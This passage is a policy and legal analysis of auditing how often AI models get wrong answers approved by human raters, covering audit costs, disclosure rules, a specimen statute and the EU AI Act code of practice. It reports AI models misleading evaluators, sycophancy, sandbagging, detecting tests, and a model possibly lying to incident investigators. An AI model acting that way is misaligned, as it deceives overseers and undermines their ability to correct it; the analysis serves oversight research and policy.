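The first two numbers are the shares of wrong answers that raters are expected to approve and to reject, 1.96 is the standard multiplier for 95% confidence, and 0.03 is the margin of error. At ten minutes each, 900 judgments take 150 hours. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* (2026) puts average US pay for this kind of work at $31 an hour, so the judgments would cost $4,650.

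Raters would soon become suspicious if every answer were wrong, so the auditor has to mix in right ones. If nine out of ten were right, the raters would make 9,000 judgments in 1,500 hours, at a cost of $46,500.

Gold labels cost far more. The auditor doesn't know in advance which answers are wrong, so experts have to check the right ones as well. If 10% of answers are wrong, finding 900 errors takes about 9,000 gold labels. If each label takes an expert one hour, at an assumed $100 an hour, the labels cost about $900,000.

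| Share of answers that are wrong | Gold labels needed | Cost of gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4,500 | $450,000 |
| 10% | 9,000 | $900,000 |
| 2% | 45,000 | $4.5 million |
| 0.5% | 180,000 | $18 million |

Each time a developer halves its model's error rate, the cost of auditing the model doubles. The most accurate models are therefore the most expensive to audit, though they are also the ones whose answers users may have stopped checking.

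These figures cover one version of a model. The example developer's model gave wrong answers to 20% of questions before training and 18% after, so auditing both versions would take about 9,500 labels and cost $950,000. A much smaller audit could show whether the rate had risen. With about 160 wrong answers from each version, which would take about 1,700 labels and cost $170,000, the auditor would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 45%.

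The assumed wage is realistic. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor claims on its website to pay an average of $86 an hour. Mercor offers $50 to $140 in a listing for an "Expert Model Trainer" and $120 in another listing on a job board for scientists. But a developer that hires through an agency pays more than the wage. The research firm Sacra estimates that Mercor's contractors receive 60–70% of what its clients pay. At the average wage, 9,000 hours would then cost the client $1.1 million to $1.3 million.

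The assumed hour per label is less certain, because an expert may need a few minutes to check a fact but several days to check a long computer program. Having three experts decide each label would triple the cost.

### What companies already pay

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. These estimates cover general safety and security audits. With a 10% error rate, the gold labels for an evaluator-deception audit could cost more than an entire AAL-1 audit.

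METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI supplied free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The inquiry covered one incident and took six days instead of the planned two.

Business groups and auditors have disagreed about whether the cost of an audit is a burden. In a US government consultation on AI accountability, summarised by the federal telecommunications agency NTIA, the US Chamber of Commerce put the price at "hundreds of thousands of dollars". The Certification Working Group replied that the costs were modest compared with those of developing the system.

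For the largest developers, the working group has the better argument. Fortune reports that Mercor alone pays its experts about $2 million a day, so the $900,000 audit would cost less than half a day of that pay. The Next Web reports that Meta expects to spend between $115 billion and $135 billion on capital investment in 2026, and even the $4.5 million audit would be less than 0.004% of that. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would take in $4.5 million in about two hours.

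Regular, detailed audits could cost much more. Suppose a developer releases six models a year and wants a separate rate for each model in each of five subjects, such as law and medicine. At $4.5 million per rate, it would spend $135 million a year, which is 0.7% of revenue for the company with $20 billion but 27% for one with $500 million. Cost could therefore explain why a small developer doesn't run detailed audits, but not why a large one hasn't published even a single rate.

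### Cheaper ways to find errors

Most of the possible savings come from needing fewer gold labels, and each method makes the audit less realistic in some way.

If the auditor chooses harder questions, which the model gets wrong 30% of the time, 3,000 labels will yield 900 errors for $300,000. The auditor can still use these errors to test whether training made errors on such questions harder to catch. But they are weak evidence of the false approval rate in everyday use, where errors may be rarer and of a different kind.

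Wen and colleagues used datasets that already included correct answers, so they didn't have to pay for new labels. They paid raters between $1 and $9 per judgment. But real requests seldom come with known correct answers. A commercial model may also have seen a published dataset during training, which could make its answers unusually accurate.

An auditor can take answers that experts have confirmed as right and plant a mistake in each, so the auditor knows every altered answer is wrong. About 900 labels would then be enough, at a cost of $90,000 plus the expense of writing the mistakes.

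Planted errors show how well raters catch the auditor's mistakes, not the model's. Success with deliberate flaws may not carry over to unintended ones, as with the probe that Wen and colleagues tested. Planted errors are more useful as a control, because if raters catch as many of them as before but miss more of the model's own errors, the raters have probably not become careless.

Another AI model could check every answer and send only the suspicious ones to experts. If a model gets 2% of 50,000 answers wrong, 1,000 are wrong. A checker that flags 90% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones would flag 900 wrong answers and 2,450 right ones, so experts would have to label 3,350 answers. This would cut the cost from $4.5 million to $335,000.

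Errors that an AI checker misses may be especially likely to fool people, so leaving out the 100 wrong answers it misses could make the auditor's estimate too low. Suppose raters approve 40% of the flagged errors and 90% of the missed ones. The auditor would report a false approval rate of 40%, but the true rate would be 45%. Experts could look for the missed errors by labeling a random sample of the answers that the checker passed. But only about one in 470 of those is wrong, so a sample of 1,000 would probably contain about two errors.

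The reliability of an audit also depends on which model does the checking. In the Hugging Face inquiry, METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the agents' messages, although a version of the same model had taken part in the attack. The Next Web reports that the investigators could not rule out that the model had lied or deliberately misled them. A developer that used its own model to find errors would face a milder form of this problem, because the checker might miss the same errors as the model under test.

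A company may already have some of the gold labels. If it pays experts to check a sample of answers for other purposes, it only has to show the same answers to ordinary raters. That could cost as little as a few thousand dollars.

### Costs outside the budget

An audit could cause delays. Labelling 9,000 answers at an hour each would occupy 100 full-time experts for just over two weeks, and 45,000 answers would take them more than eleven weeks. Sacra says some Mercor projects use more than 5,000 contractors, so a developer could speed up the work if enough of them were qualified. But it can't finish the audit until it has a final model to test, and a late change to training could make the result out of date.

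Delaying a release for an audit can cost more than the audit itself. If a new model would bring in an extra $10 million a day, a two-week delay would cost $140 million. The developer could release the model first and audit it afterwards, but this risks exposing users to a fault it has not yet measured. That risk is easier to accept when the company can quickly restore the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

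The Frontier Model Forum says that few people combine skill in testing AI models with deep knowledge of a specialist field. Gold labelling mostly requires the specialist knowledge, which is easier to find than the combination. But only a handful of people may be able to check an answer at the edge of current research, and the developer may want them to create training data instead. The developer can make up for some of that lost data by training its next model on the gold labels once the audit is over.

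Small mistakes in the experts' gold labels distort the reported rate more as a model improves. Suppose 20 of a model's 1,000 answers are wrong, and raters approve 6 of them, or 30%. The experts catch all 20 but also mislabel 1% of the right answers, about 10, as wrong. Raters approve 9 of these because they are in fact right. The auditor counts 15 approvals out of 30 supposedly wrong answers and reports a rate of 50%. If 200 of the answers had been wrong and raters had still approved 30% of them, the same 1% mistake would have raised the reported rate only to about 32%.

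A second expert could re-check every answer that the first labelled wrong. In an audit of 45,000 answers with a 2% error rate, that would require about 1,350 more labels, at a cost of about $135,000. Re-checking helps when the first expert has made a mistake, but not when competent experts disagree, as they may about a legal strategy or an economic forecast. An auditor would have to leave such questions out or report them separately, and they may be the questions on which a persuasive wrong answer is hardest to recognise.

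## What a disclosure rule must contain to produce the measurement

A legislature that wants to know how often AI models mislead their evaluators can impose three duties on developers: to test their models whether or not they want the answer, to report results to a public authority, and to publish results. A law can impose any of these duties without the others, and the choice matters most for a company that has not run the audit.

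| What the law requires | If the example developer has never measured its rate | If it has measured 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Publish known results | It has nothing to publish, so it complies | Everyone learns the figure |
| Report known results | It has nothing to report, so it complies | Only the authority learns the figure |
| Test | It breaks the law until it tests | It complies and may keep the figure private |
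| Test and report | It breaks the law until it tests | Only the authority learns the figure |
| Test and publish | It breaks the law until it tests | Everyone learns the figure |

If a rule requires a company to publish only what it already knows, the company can comply without running any tests. For example, OpenAI had not tested the April 2025 update to GPT-4o for sycophancy, so it could have published every test result it had without revealing anything about it.

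### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

This gap would matter less if developers measured the rate anyway, but a duty to publish it also gives them less reason to measure it. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) studies firms whose products may harm customers. A firm doesn't know how much harm its product causes but can pay to find out. Customers can't tell whether a firm has found out, though a firm that has can prove the result to them.

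When disclosure is voluntary, a firm can publish a good result or withhold a bad one and look like a firm that hasn't tested, as in Dye's model. A duty to disclose makes testing less valuable in two ways. Firms that test can no longer hide bad results, and customers no longer suspect a firm that reports no result of hiding a bad one.

An example with invented figures shows how large the effect can be. A million people are considering subscribing to an AI model, and the values they place on it are spread evenly from $0 to $100. Errors they miss will cost each subscriber either nothing or $30, with equal probability, and only an audit can reveal which. Subscribers therefore subtract their expected loss from what they are willing to pay. The company has no running costs and charges the most profitable price. Half of the firms in the market have tested.

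| | Firms may hide results | Firms must publish results |
|---|---|---|
| Profit without a test | $16.0 million | $18.1 million |
| Average profit with a test, before its cost | $20.5 million | $18.6 million |
| Value of the test to the firm | $4.5 million | $0.6 million |

Auditing both versions of the example developer's model would cost about $950,000. The company would pay for the audit if it could hide a bad result, but not if it had to publish it. The duty to publish would therefore prevent an audit whose information would be worth about $1.1 million to society by Polinsky and Shavell's measure, which assumes that everyone who would benefit from the product gets it.

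Voluntary disclosure is still not always better, because once a firm has tested, a duty to disclose lets customers respond to bad results as well as good ones. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either voluntary or mandatory disclosure can be better for society, but they found no simple way to say when.

Liability for harm can change the result. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it was careless. In the model, every firm takes enough care to avoid paying, so customers still bear the harm and the conclusions stay the same. Under strict liability, a firm compensates customers however careful it was. Customers then don't need to know the risk, so the two disclosure rules have the same effect. The firm still has a reason to test, because testing helps it set a price that covers the claims it expects.

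If customers can also reduce the harm, for instance by checking a chatbot's answers, a strictly liable firm may want to publish even a bad result so that customers take more care. This requires courts to deny compensation to careless customers.

AI developers in the United States do not face strict liability of this kind, and some people who act on a wrong answer will never discover the error. The negligence result also does not account for the problem in the earlier liability example, where knowing about an unfixed fault made the company's liability six times higher. Firms in Polinsky and Shavell's model decide how careful to be before they learn the risk, so learning it can't raise their liability in this way.

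Other assumptions fit AI imperfectly. The model assumes that each firm has a different product, so one firm's result reveals nothing about another's. AI developers, however, train their models in similar ways. The model also assumes that the state can find out whether a firm has a result, which is harder if a company keeps raters' verdicts and gold labels in separate training files and has never combined them. Finally, a developer could use an audit to repair its model, so it has some reason to test under any rule.

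### What a duty to test adds

Polinsky and Shavell point out that if the government could regulate testing perfectly, it should require disclosure too, since firms could no longer respond by testing less. They leave such regulation out of their analysis because a regulator may not know what a test would cost each firm. But a regulator could estimate the cost of an evaluator-deception audit fairly well from the AI model's error rate and experts' pay.

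Customers are also less likely to excuse a company's silence if they know it had a duty to test. In the worked example of Dye's model, 41% of tested firms hid their results when customers thought half of all firms had tested, but only 9% did when customers thought 99% had. A legal duty to test could reduce hiding in the same way if customers believed that companies obeyed it. The authority could help by publishing the date of each audit, even if the law kept the result confidential, because customers would then know that a silent company had a figure. Some companies would still stay silent if publishing would harm them enough, so a duty to publish would remain useful.

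Government testing requirements can be narrow even for products much simpler than AI. Polinsky and Shavell note that US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame but not the toxicity of the smoke. A rule that told AI developers to "test for deception" would leave them far more room to choose an easy test.

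### Five questions for any law

These problems suggest five questions to ask of a law that might require the measurement.

| Question | How the law could fall short |
|---|---|
| Does it reach this behaviour? | It covers only catastrophic harm, so a convincing wrong answer about medicine falls outside it |
| Does it require a test? | It requires only a description of whatever tests the company chose to run |
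| Does it fix the method? | The company can choose the most flattering measure |
| Who sees the result? | An authority receives it in confidence, and customers learn nothing |
| What happens if the answer is false or missing? | The penalty costs less than compliance |

A disclosure rule must specify the method because a developer could make its results look better without making a false statement. The example developer could report that only 9.9% of the answers its raters approved were wrong, and leave out the 45% false approval rate. It could also choose easy questions, give raters unlimited time, or use a "before" version that had already been through part of RLHF. Even an audit duty like the one in Illinois won't produce the false approval rate unless someone tells the auditor to measure it.

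An authority can easily notice a missing report, but a false one is harder to detect. Suppose an honest figure would cost the developer $20 million in lost sales, and the authority catches one false figure in ten. The fine would have to exceed $200 million to make false reporting more expensive, on average, than honest reporting. If an outside auditor raised the chance of detection to one in two, a fine above $40 million would be enough.

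### Whether legal protection increases reporting

A government could instead encourage companies to measure by limiting how others can use the results against them. US law already offers such protections to hospitals, pilots, and companies that check their own compliance with environmental law.

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals send information about medical errors to patient safety organizations, which analyse it. The Act protects "patient safety work product", which includes data and analyses that a hospital prepares for these organizations and sends to them. Lawyers can't obtain this material through a subpoena or discovery, or use it as evidence in a civil case, but a court can admit it in a criminal case under strict conditions. The protection also survives when a hospital shares the material in ways the Act permits, whereas a company that shares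 an ordinary privileged audit may lose the privilege.

There is little evidence that the Act has greatly increased reporting. HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), a review by the US health department's inspector general, found that the protections had encouraged some hospitals to take part. Other hospitals did not trust the protections, partly because state courts disagreed about what they covered. In 2022, the national database received 200,110 reports, while one patient safety organization told the inspectors it collected 500,000 a year. Only three of the 44 organizations known to work with hospitals sent data to the national database that year.

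Hospitals seem to have become better at recording harm. Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026) compares two of the inspector general's reports. The 2012 report found that hospitals had missed 86% of harm events. The 2025 report, which covered patients hospitalized in 2018, found that hospitals had missed 49%. These figures don't show whether the legal protection contributed. The most common reason staff gave for missing an event was that they had not considered it harm.

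Raters who approve a wrong answer because they didn't notice the error can't report it, even if they are protected when they report problems. A protected channel for raters' reports would therefore miss most of what an evaluator-deception audit measures.

Aviation regulators have tried immunity as well. From 1968 to 1971, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave airmen immunity for reporting near midair collisions, according to Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007). The Aviation Safety Reporting System followed in 1976. NASA (2021) describes an earlier case in which pilots had reported a hazard to their own company, but there was no way to share the report with other airlines. NASA runs the system, and the FAA pays for it and offers limited immunity. The FAA also promises not to use the reports in enforcement, except for accidents and crimes, according to CFI Notebook's *Aviation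 Safety Reporting Program*.

The system's director, Linda Connell, told InvestigateWest that the number of reports was breaking records every day, although its funding had been flat since 1997. The growth shows that people use the system, but an increase in flights would also produce more reports, so it doesn't show how much the immunity contributed. A pilot also usually knows about a near miss and only has to decide whether to report it, whereas an AI developer would have to pay for an audit before it had anything to report.

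Environmental audits are closer to the developer's situation, because a company has to look for violations before it can disclose them. Oregon created a legal privilege for such audits in 1993, and other states followed. The federal Environmental Protection Agency opposed these privileges and instead offers lower penalties to companies that find a violation themselves, report it promptly and correct it, usually within 60 days. Researchers can count the disclosures made under the federal policy, but it is difficult to tell whether the state privileges led to more audits, because they help companies keep those audits private.

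### What injured people could lose

The main objection to a privilege is that it can keep evidence from the people who need it. If a privilege covered the example developer's audit, the man who took too much medicine on its chatbot's advice couldn't use the audit to show what the company knew.

Experts at a patient safety group told HHS OIG that hospitals might already be using their protection to avoid accountability for harm. According to government guidance described by Healthcare Dive, some providers were improperly withholding patient information. Some stored all their information in the protected system, then claimed they couldn't release any of it.

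A narrower law could protect the company's analysis but leave the underlying facts open to discovery. The Patient Safety Act takes this approach, leaving medical records, bills and other original records open. A similar law for AI might leave the model's answers and the raters' ordinary verdicts open but protect gold labels that the company bought for the audit. An injured person would then have to pay experts to label the answers again, which could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. To prevent this, the law would have to state that gold labels count as facts.

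The rule could instead require the company to file the result confidentially and publish it later. Developers already seem more willing to publish bad figures for models they are replacing. But if publication waits until the model's replacement, customers will learn the rate too late to act on it. A fixed limit, such as six months, would prevent a company from delaying publication indefinitely.

A law could also withdraw protection if the company leaves the fault unfixed. This would be fairer to users but would encourage testing less. In the liability example, testing paid only if the company had at least a 96% chance of fixing the fault. If courts could never use the audit, so that an unfixed fault cost the company no more than it would have without a test, a 33% chance would be enough. Withdrawing protection when a repair fails keeps the threshold close to 96%. The law could lower the threshold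 by also protecting a company that can't fix the fault but gives users a specific warning about it.

A duty to test makes a broad privilege harder to justify, because the company can no longer lawfully avoid knowing how often its models mislead human evaluators. Some protection could still encourage the company to run more tests than the law requires.

### Who should run the audit, and who should pay

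A law that requires an audit must also specify who can run it. Brundage and colleagues report that developers now usually negotiate a separate, confidential contract with each outside evaluator. An evaluator may soften an embarrassing conclusion for fear of losing access to the next model.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be independent of the companies they audit. A lead auditor should hold no direct stake in the company, and people who move between the company and the auditing firm should normally have a cooling-off period. An auditing firm should also not depend heavily on one client. Financial regulators and professional bodies often treat 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees coming from one client as a warning level, but Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher one because there are so few frontier developers.

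The auditor's pay should not depend on the result. They think even this is not enough if the company chooses the auditor, because the auditor will want to be hired again. They suggest that insurers, business customers, a regulator-run fund or an industry levy could pay for audits. They don't recommend any one of these but call for research, with progress by the end of 2026.

Brundage and colleagues see particular promise in payment by insurers, which lose money if they underestimate a risk. But insurers lose money only when someone makes a claim, and people who never notice that a chatbot misled them won't make one. Brundage's institute, AVERI, may also have an interest in the question. Its funders include employees of leading AI companies and an AI insurer, the AI Underwriting Company, according to The Decoder.

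A levy would avoid this problem and could be small. A 0.1% levy on a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would raise $20 million, enough for about 21 audits at $950,000 each.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures, so that a company can't limit them to convenient ones. But if auditors choose different measures, companies' results could be impossible to compare. A law could avoid this by requiring a false approval rate and letting the auditor choose the questions. The auditor could register the method before seeing any results, which Brundage and colleagues also favour.

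Under their proposal, the company's board and in some cases a regulator would receive the full report, while the public would receive a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair. If a company refused access without good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors sometimes do. An audit of how often models mislead evaluators would need a stricter rule, because a fair summary could still leave out that rate.

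They support limited legal protection for auditors, who might otherwise fear a lawsuit from a company whose share price fell after a critical report. They are more cautious about proposals to protect developers from liability in return for being audited. They think broad protection in exchange for a shallow audit by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off.

A product that behaves differently under test can fool even an independent auditor. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) call this the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose software detected emissions tests. A test that uses questions from real users is harder for a model to detect.

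### A specimen clause

The following text is an illustration, not a quotation from any law or bill. It would apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

> **(1) Test.** Within 60 days after a developer releases a model or an update that it trained on human ratings, or on scores from a system that imitates them, an independent auditor shall measure the false approval rate of that version and of the comparison versions. **(2) Method.** The false approval rate is the number of wrong outputs that human evaluators approve, divided by the number of wrong outputs they judge. The comparison versions are the last version before any such training and, for an update, the version it replaces. The developer shall deliver fixed copies of all versions before it sees any questions. The auditor shall draw questions at random from users' requests, remove personal information, and put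 the same questions to every version. Experts who do not know which version wrote an output shall decide whether it is wrong. Evaluators shall have the same qualifications and time limit as the developer's own. They shall judge at least 160 wrong outputs from each version, mixed with right ones. If fewer than 2% of a version's outputs are wrong, the auditor may choose harder questions for every version and shall disclose this. **(3) Report and publication.** The auditor shall send the full report to the authority and the developer at the same time. Within 30 days, the authority shall publish every rate, its margin of error, the subject areas, and the evaluators' qualifications and time limit. It shall not publish the questions or the developer's instructions to raters. **(4) Auditor.** The authority shall choose the auditor and pay it from a levy on developers. The auditor shall have no financial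 interest in the developer. **(5) Use in court.** Outputs, evaluators' verdicts and gold labels remain open to discovery. A claimant may not use the report to prove what the developer knew if, within 60 days of receiving it, the developer fixed the fault or gave users a specific warning. **(6) Penalties.** A developer that prevents the audit, or gives the auditor false or incomplete material, shall pay up to 2% of its annual revenue. The authority shall publish any refusal of access.

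Part 1 creates the duty to test and names the behaviour, so a developer can't argue that misleading a rater falls outside the law. It also covers scores from reward models, which imitate human ratings, because a company could otherwise avoid the duty by training only on those scores. The audit takes place after release so that it doesn't delay the model, but some people may use a faulty version before it is audited.

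Part 2 prevents the company from choosing a more flattering measure or an easier set of questions. Comparing the model with the version from before training on ratings shows the total effect of that training, while comparing it with the version that an update replaces shows the effect of the latest change. With the minimum of 160 wrong outputs, the auditor would usually detect a rise as large as the example developer's but often miss a smaller one. The exception for accurate models limits the cost of finding errors, though it makes the rate less representative of everyday use.

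Under part 3, the developer can't delay or edit the report before the authority sees it. The authority publishes the rates, which might weaken a First Amendment objection like xAI's because the company doesn't have to make the statement itself. Readers get enough detail to interpret the rates without the instructions to raters being revealed to rivals.

Part 4 removes the auditor's need to please the company it audits. The auditor would still depend on the authority for work, so the authority should choose from a reasonably large pool and publish its reasons.

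Part 5 is a compromise. An injured person can still obtain the data and have an expert calculate the rate, but can use the report to prove the company's knowledge only if the company failed to act on it in time.

Part 6 would allow a fine of up to $400 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue, twice the $200 million needed in the earlier example. For a company just above the $500 million threshold, the maximum would be about $10 million. That is more than most audits cost, but it might not deter a company that expected to lose $20 million in sales by letting the auditor find the true rate.

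## The EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Act requires some developers to test their models for large-scale harm, but neither the Act nor its code of practice mentions how often human evaluators approve wrong answers. A duty to measure this would have to come from more general wording.

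### Binding duties and a voluntary code

Article 53 requires companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build products on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Under Annex XI, the documentation must include the training methods and what the training optimises for. A developer that trains on human ratings would have to describe this, but it could do so without checking whether the ratings were right.

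Article 55 adds duties for the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". Their developers must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

These articles are short, so the Commission asked independent experts to write a more detailed code of practice, which it published on 10 July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs the code can follow it to show that it complies with the Act, though this isn't conclusive proof. Other companies have to show compliance in their own way.

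The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and it is not on the list.

Articles 53 and 55 still apply to Meta. In 2025 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the code's safety chapter as the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test their models. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could well judge Meta's methods against that chapter too.

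The signatories also have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. In March 2026 it discussed harmful manipulation, one of the risks in the safety chapter. If the taskforce agreed on a common way to check human judgments, no company would have to be the first to publish or report a bad figure.

### Where a misled rater might fit

Signatories of the transparency chapter fill in a Model Documentation Form. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the form's headings cover licensing, the model's identity and technical details, intended uses, the software it works with, training methods, training data, and energy and computing use. None covers the accuracy of human ratings.

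The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) is more promising because several of its provisions are closely related to the problem of misled raters. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It also lists model features that could give rise to these risks.

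| Provision | What it covers | How it relates to a misled rater |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix 1.3.1 | Capabilities to manipulate, persuade or deceive, and to evade human oversight | A persuasive wrong answer may draw on the same skills |
| Appendix 1.3.2 | Tendencies to hallucinate, produce misinformation or perform unreliably | These lead to wrong answers, whether or not anyone believes them |
| Appendix 1.4, harmful manipulation | Strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | It covers false beliefs, but an ordinary mistake isn't strategic |
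| Appendix 1.4, loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Supervisors who approve bad work may fail to correct the model |
| Glossary, "deception" | Behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others | No intent is necessary, so a rise in false approval could qualify |

The glossary entry is the closest match. If training had made a model better at getting errors past raters, the model would be systematically producing false beliefs, even if nothing in its internal activity resembled lying. But the chapter lists "deception" as a possible source of systemic risk. A developer has to consider such sources when it identifies risks, but it doesn't have to quantify each one.

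Under Measure 7.6 of the code, a signatory must finish reassessing a model before releasing a change if it has good reason to think that the change has seriously weakened its case for the model's safety. The heavy flattery introduced by the April 2025 update to GPT-4o might qualify, since Appendix 1.1 mentions risks to public mental health. But OpenAI's user tests had been favourable, so even with this rule in place, the company might have seen no reason to reassess the model. The first monitoring method suggested in Measure 3.5 is collecting user feedback, the kind of evidence that had misled OpenAI.

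### The case that the developer must measure its rate

To show that the example developer has to measure its false approval rate, the AI Office could start from the tests that Article 55 already requires. Some of these tests depend on human judgment, such as when people read a model's work to see whether it stayed within its instructions. If the model has become better at getting errors past people, the results of those tests are unreliable.

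Suppose reviewers check 1,000 tasks carried out by each version of the developer's model, that each version broke its instructions in 40 of them, and that the reviewers are misled as often as the developer's raters. They would then approve 30% of the tasks with broken instructions before RLHF and 45% after it.

| | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in which the model broke its instructions | 40 | 40 |
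| Bad cases that reviewers approve | 12 | 18 |
| Bad cases that reviewers find | 28 | 22 |
| Rate that the developer reports | 2.8% | 2.2% |

The developer would report that training had made the model better behaved, when the model had only become harder to check.

The bias can also make a model seem more dangerous than it is. Suppose a model answers 200 questions about making a dangerous chemical and gets 100 right. If graders approve 90% of the right answers and 45% of the wrong ones, they will count 135 as correct. Overestimating the danger is safer than underestimating it, but the developer can't correct for either bias without knowing how often its reviewers and graders are wrong.

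Appendix 3.1 of the code requires evaluations to have "internal validity", which the glossary defines as results that are "as accurate as scientifically possible" in the test setting. One way the code suggests showing this is to avoid labelling bias, particularly where human annotators are involved. Measure 4.1 also requires a safety margin that allows for the limitations of the developer's tests. A developer would probably struggle to choose a suitable margin without knowing how many bad cases its reviewers miss.

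A signatory would also find it hard to claim ignorance of the problem. In the code, Samwald and colleagues define "state of the art" as the forefront of relevant research, which plausibly includes the experiment by Wen and colleagues and the dispute that followed. They ask signatories to interpret the code in light of its purpose, so the absence of the words "false approval rate" would not settle whether the code requires measuring it.

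### The case that it need not

The developer's best reply is that ordinary wrong answers are not a systemic risk. Article 3(65) limits the term to risks that are "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Wen and colleagues found that raters were misled by models with about seven billion parameters, far from the frontier even in 2024. If small models can mislead raters too, the risk is arguably not specific to the most advanced ones.

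The people who led the drafting of the safety chapter support a narrow reading. In a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they expected only about 5 to 15 companies to have these duties. They urged the Commission to state clearly that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

An ordinary error doesn't fit the code's definition of harmful manipulation well either, because the code describes such manipulation as strategic and aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. A chatbot that gives one person a convincing but wrong answer about a medicine hasn't targeted anyone. If millions of people received similar answers, the effect could be large, but the developer could still argue that the answers were mistakes with no strategy behind them.

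The developer also has wide discretion over methods. Measure 3.2 gives examples of suitable tests, including question sets, benchmarks, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and studies of how much a model helps people with a task, but it doesn't require any particular one. To show that its human annotators are reliable, a developer could hide from them which model wrote each answer, or report how often they agree with one another. Neither would reveal the false approval rate. For example, three raters would agree perfectly if they all believed the same persuasive wrong answer.

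Appendix 3.2 requires developers to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators during tests. Its example is sandbagging, in which a model performs badly on purpose to hide what it can do. A developer could look for sandbagging without checking whether people accept the model's wrong answers.

The argument about unreliable evidence also has a gap, because Appendix 3 covers the people who judge tests of systemic risk, and they may not be the people whose ratings train the model. The developer could give those tests to experts with plenty of time, or use problems that a computer can check. It could then have good evidence about systemic risk without knowing how often the model misleads its ordinary raters.

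A model also doesn't need independent outside testing if it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Under Appendix 2, a developer may treat it that way if it scores no higher on quick benchmarks and has no known differences that would foreseeably increase the risk. A change to a chatbot's manner could easily leave its benchmark scores unchanged, and a developer that has never measured the chatbot's false approval rate won't know whether that rate has changed. The exemption therefore gives developers a small reason not to measure it.

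On balance, the developer has the better argument about the general rate for everyday questions before and after RLHF, but the AI Office has the better argument about tests of systemic risk that people judge. The developer should know how often those people approve bad results. If it relied on their verdicts without checking, it would struggle to argue that its evidence was as accurate as scientifically possible. No court or regulator has yet ruled on either question.

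### What a developer must report if it already knows

A developer that has measured the rate may have to report it. Before releasing a model, a signatory of the safety chapter prepares a Model Report for the AI Office. Measure 7.3 requires this report to include all evaluation results relevant to understanding systemic risks, an explanation of how the company ran and scored each test, and a comparison of scores across versions of the model. If the example developer used similar raters in its risk tests, it would have trouble explaining why a 45% false approval rate was irrelevant.

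Measure 7.1 requires a signatory to describe the model's tendencies and how it trained the model, and to provide a specification of how it intends the model to behave, including the principles the model should follow and its system prompt. The specification might well promise honest and accurate answers, but it only has to state what the company intends. A false approval rate would show how far the model falls short of those intentions.

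The public sees much less than the AI Office does.

| Material | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Model Documentation Form | On request | Encouraged, not required |
| Model Report | In full, normally by the day of release | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risks |
| Sample inputs and outputs from each relevant test | At least five chosen at random, and more on request | Not required |
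| Detailed records of evaluations | On request | Not required |
| Findings of independent evaluators who study a released model | Reports on tests that inform the risk assessment | Evaluators may publish their findings |

Under Measure 10.2, the public summary needs only a high-level description of the results, and the company may remove sensitive commercial information. The example developer could write that human review "has known limitations" and leave out the 45%, so customers would not see the figure that the AI Office has.

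Confidentiality makes honest reporting less commercially risky, because customers won't leave over a figure they never see. Developers still have reason to fear litigation, because an American plaintiff could demand their own copy of the Model Report in discovery.

If someone dies or suffers serious harm after following a chatbot's advice, a signatory may also have to file an incident report. Under Measure 9.3, the signatory has 10 days to report after learning that its model was involved in a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health. It must eventually analyse the cause, including the outputs that led to the harm. That analysis could show the AI Office how one convincing error caused harm, but not how common such errors are.

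### Outside evaluators and publication

Independent evaluators are the most likely source of a published rate under the code. Appendix 3.5 requires outside evaluators to test for each systemic risk, unless the model counts as "similarly safe" or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. They must be financially independent of the company, which has to give them enough access, information and time. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. But the company chooses the evaluators, and their task is to test for systemic risk.

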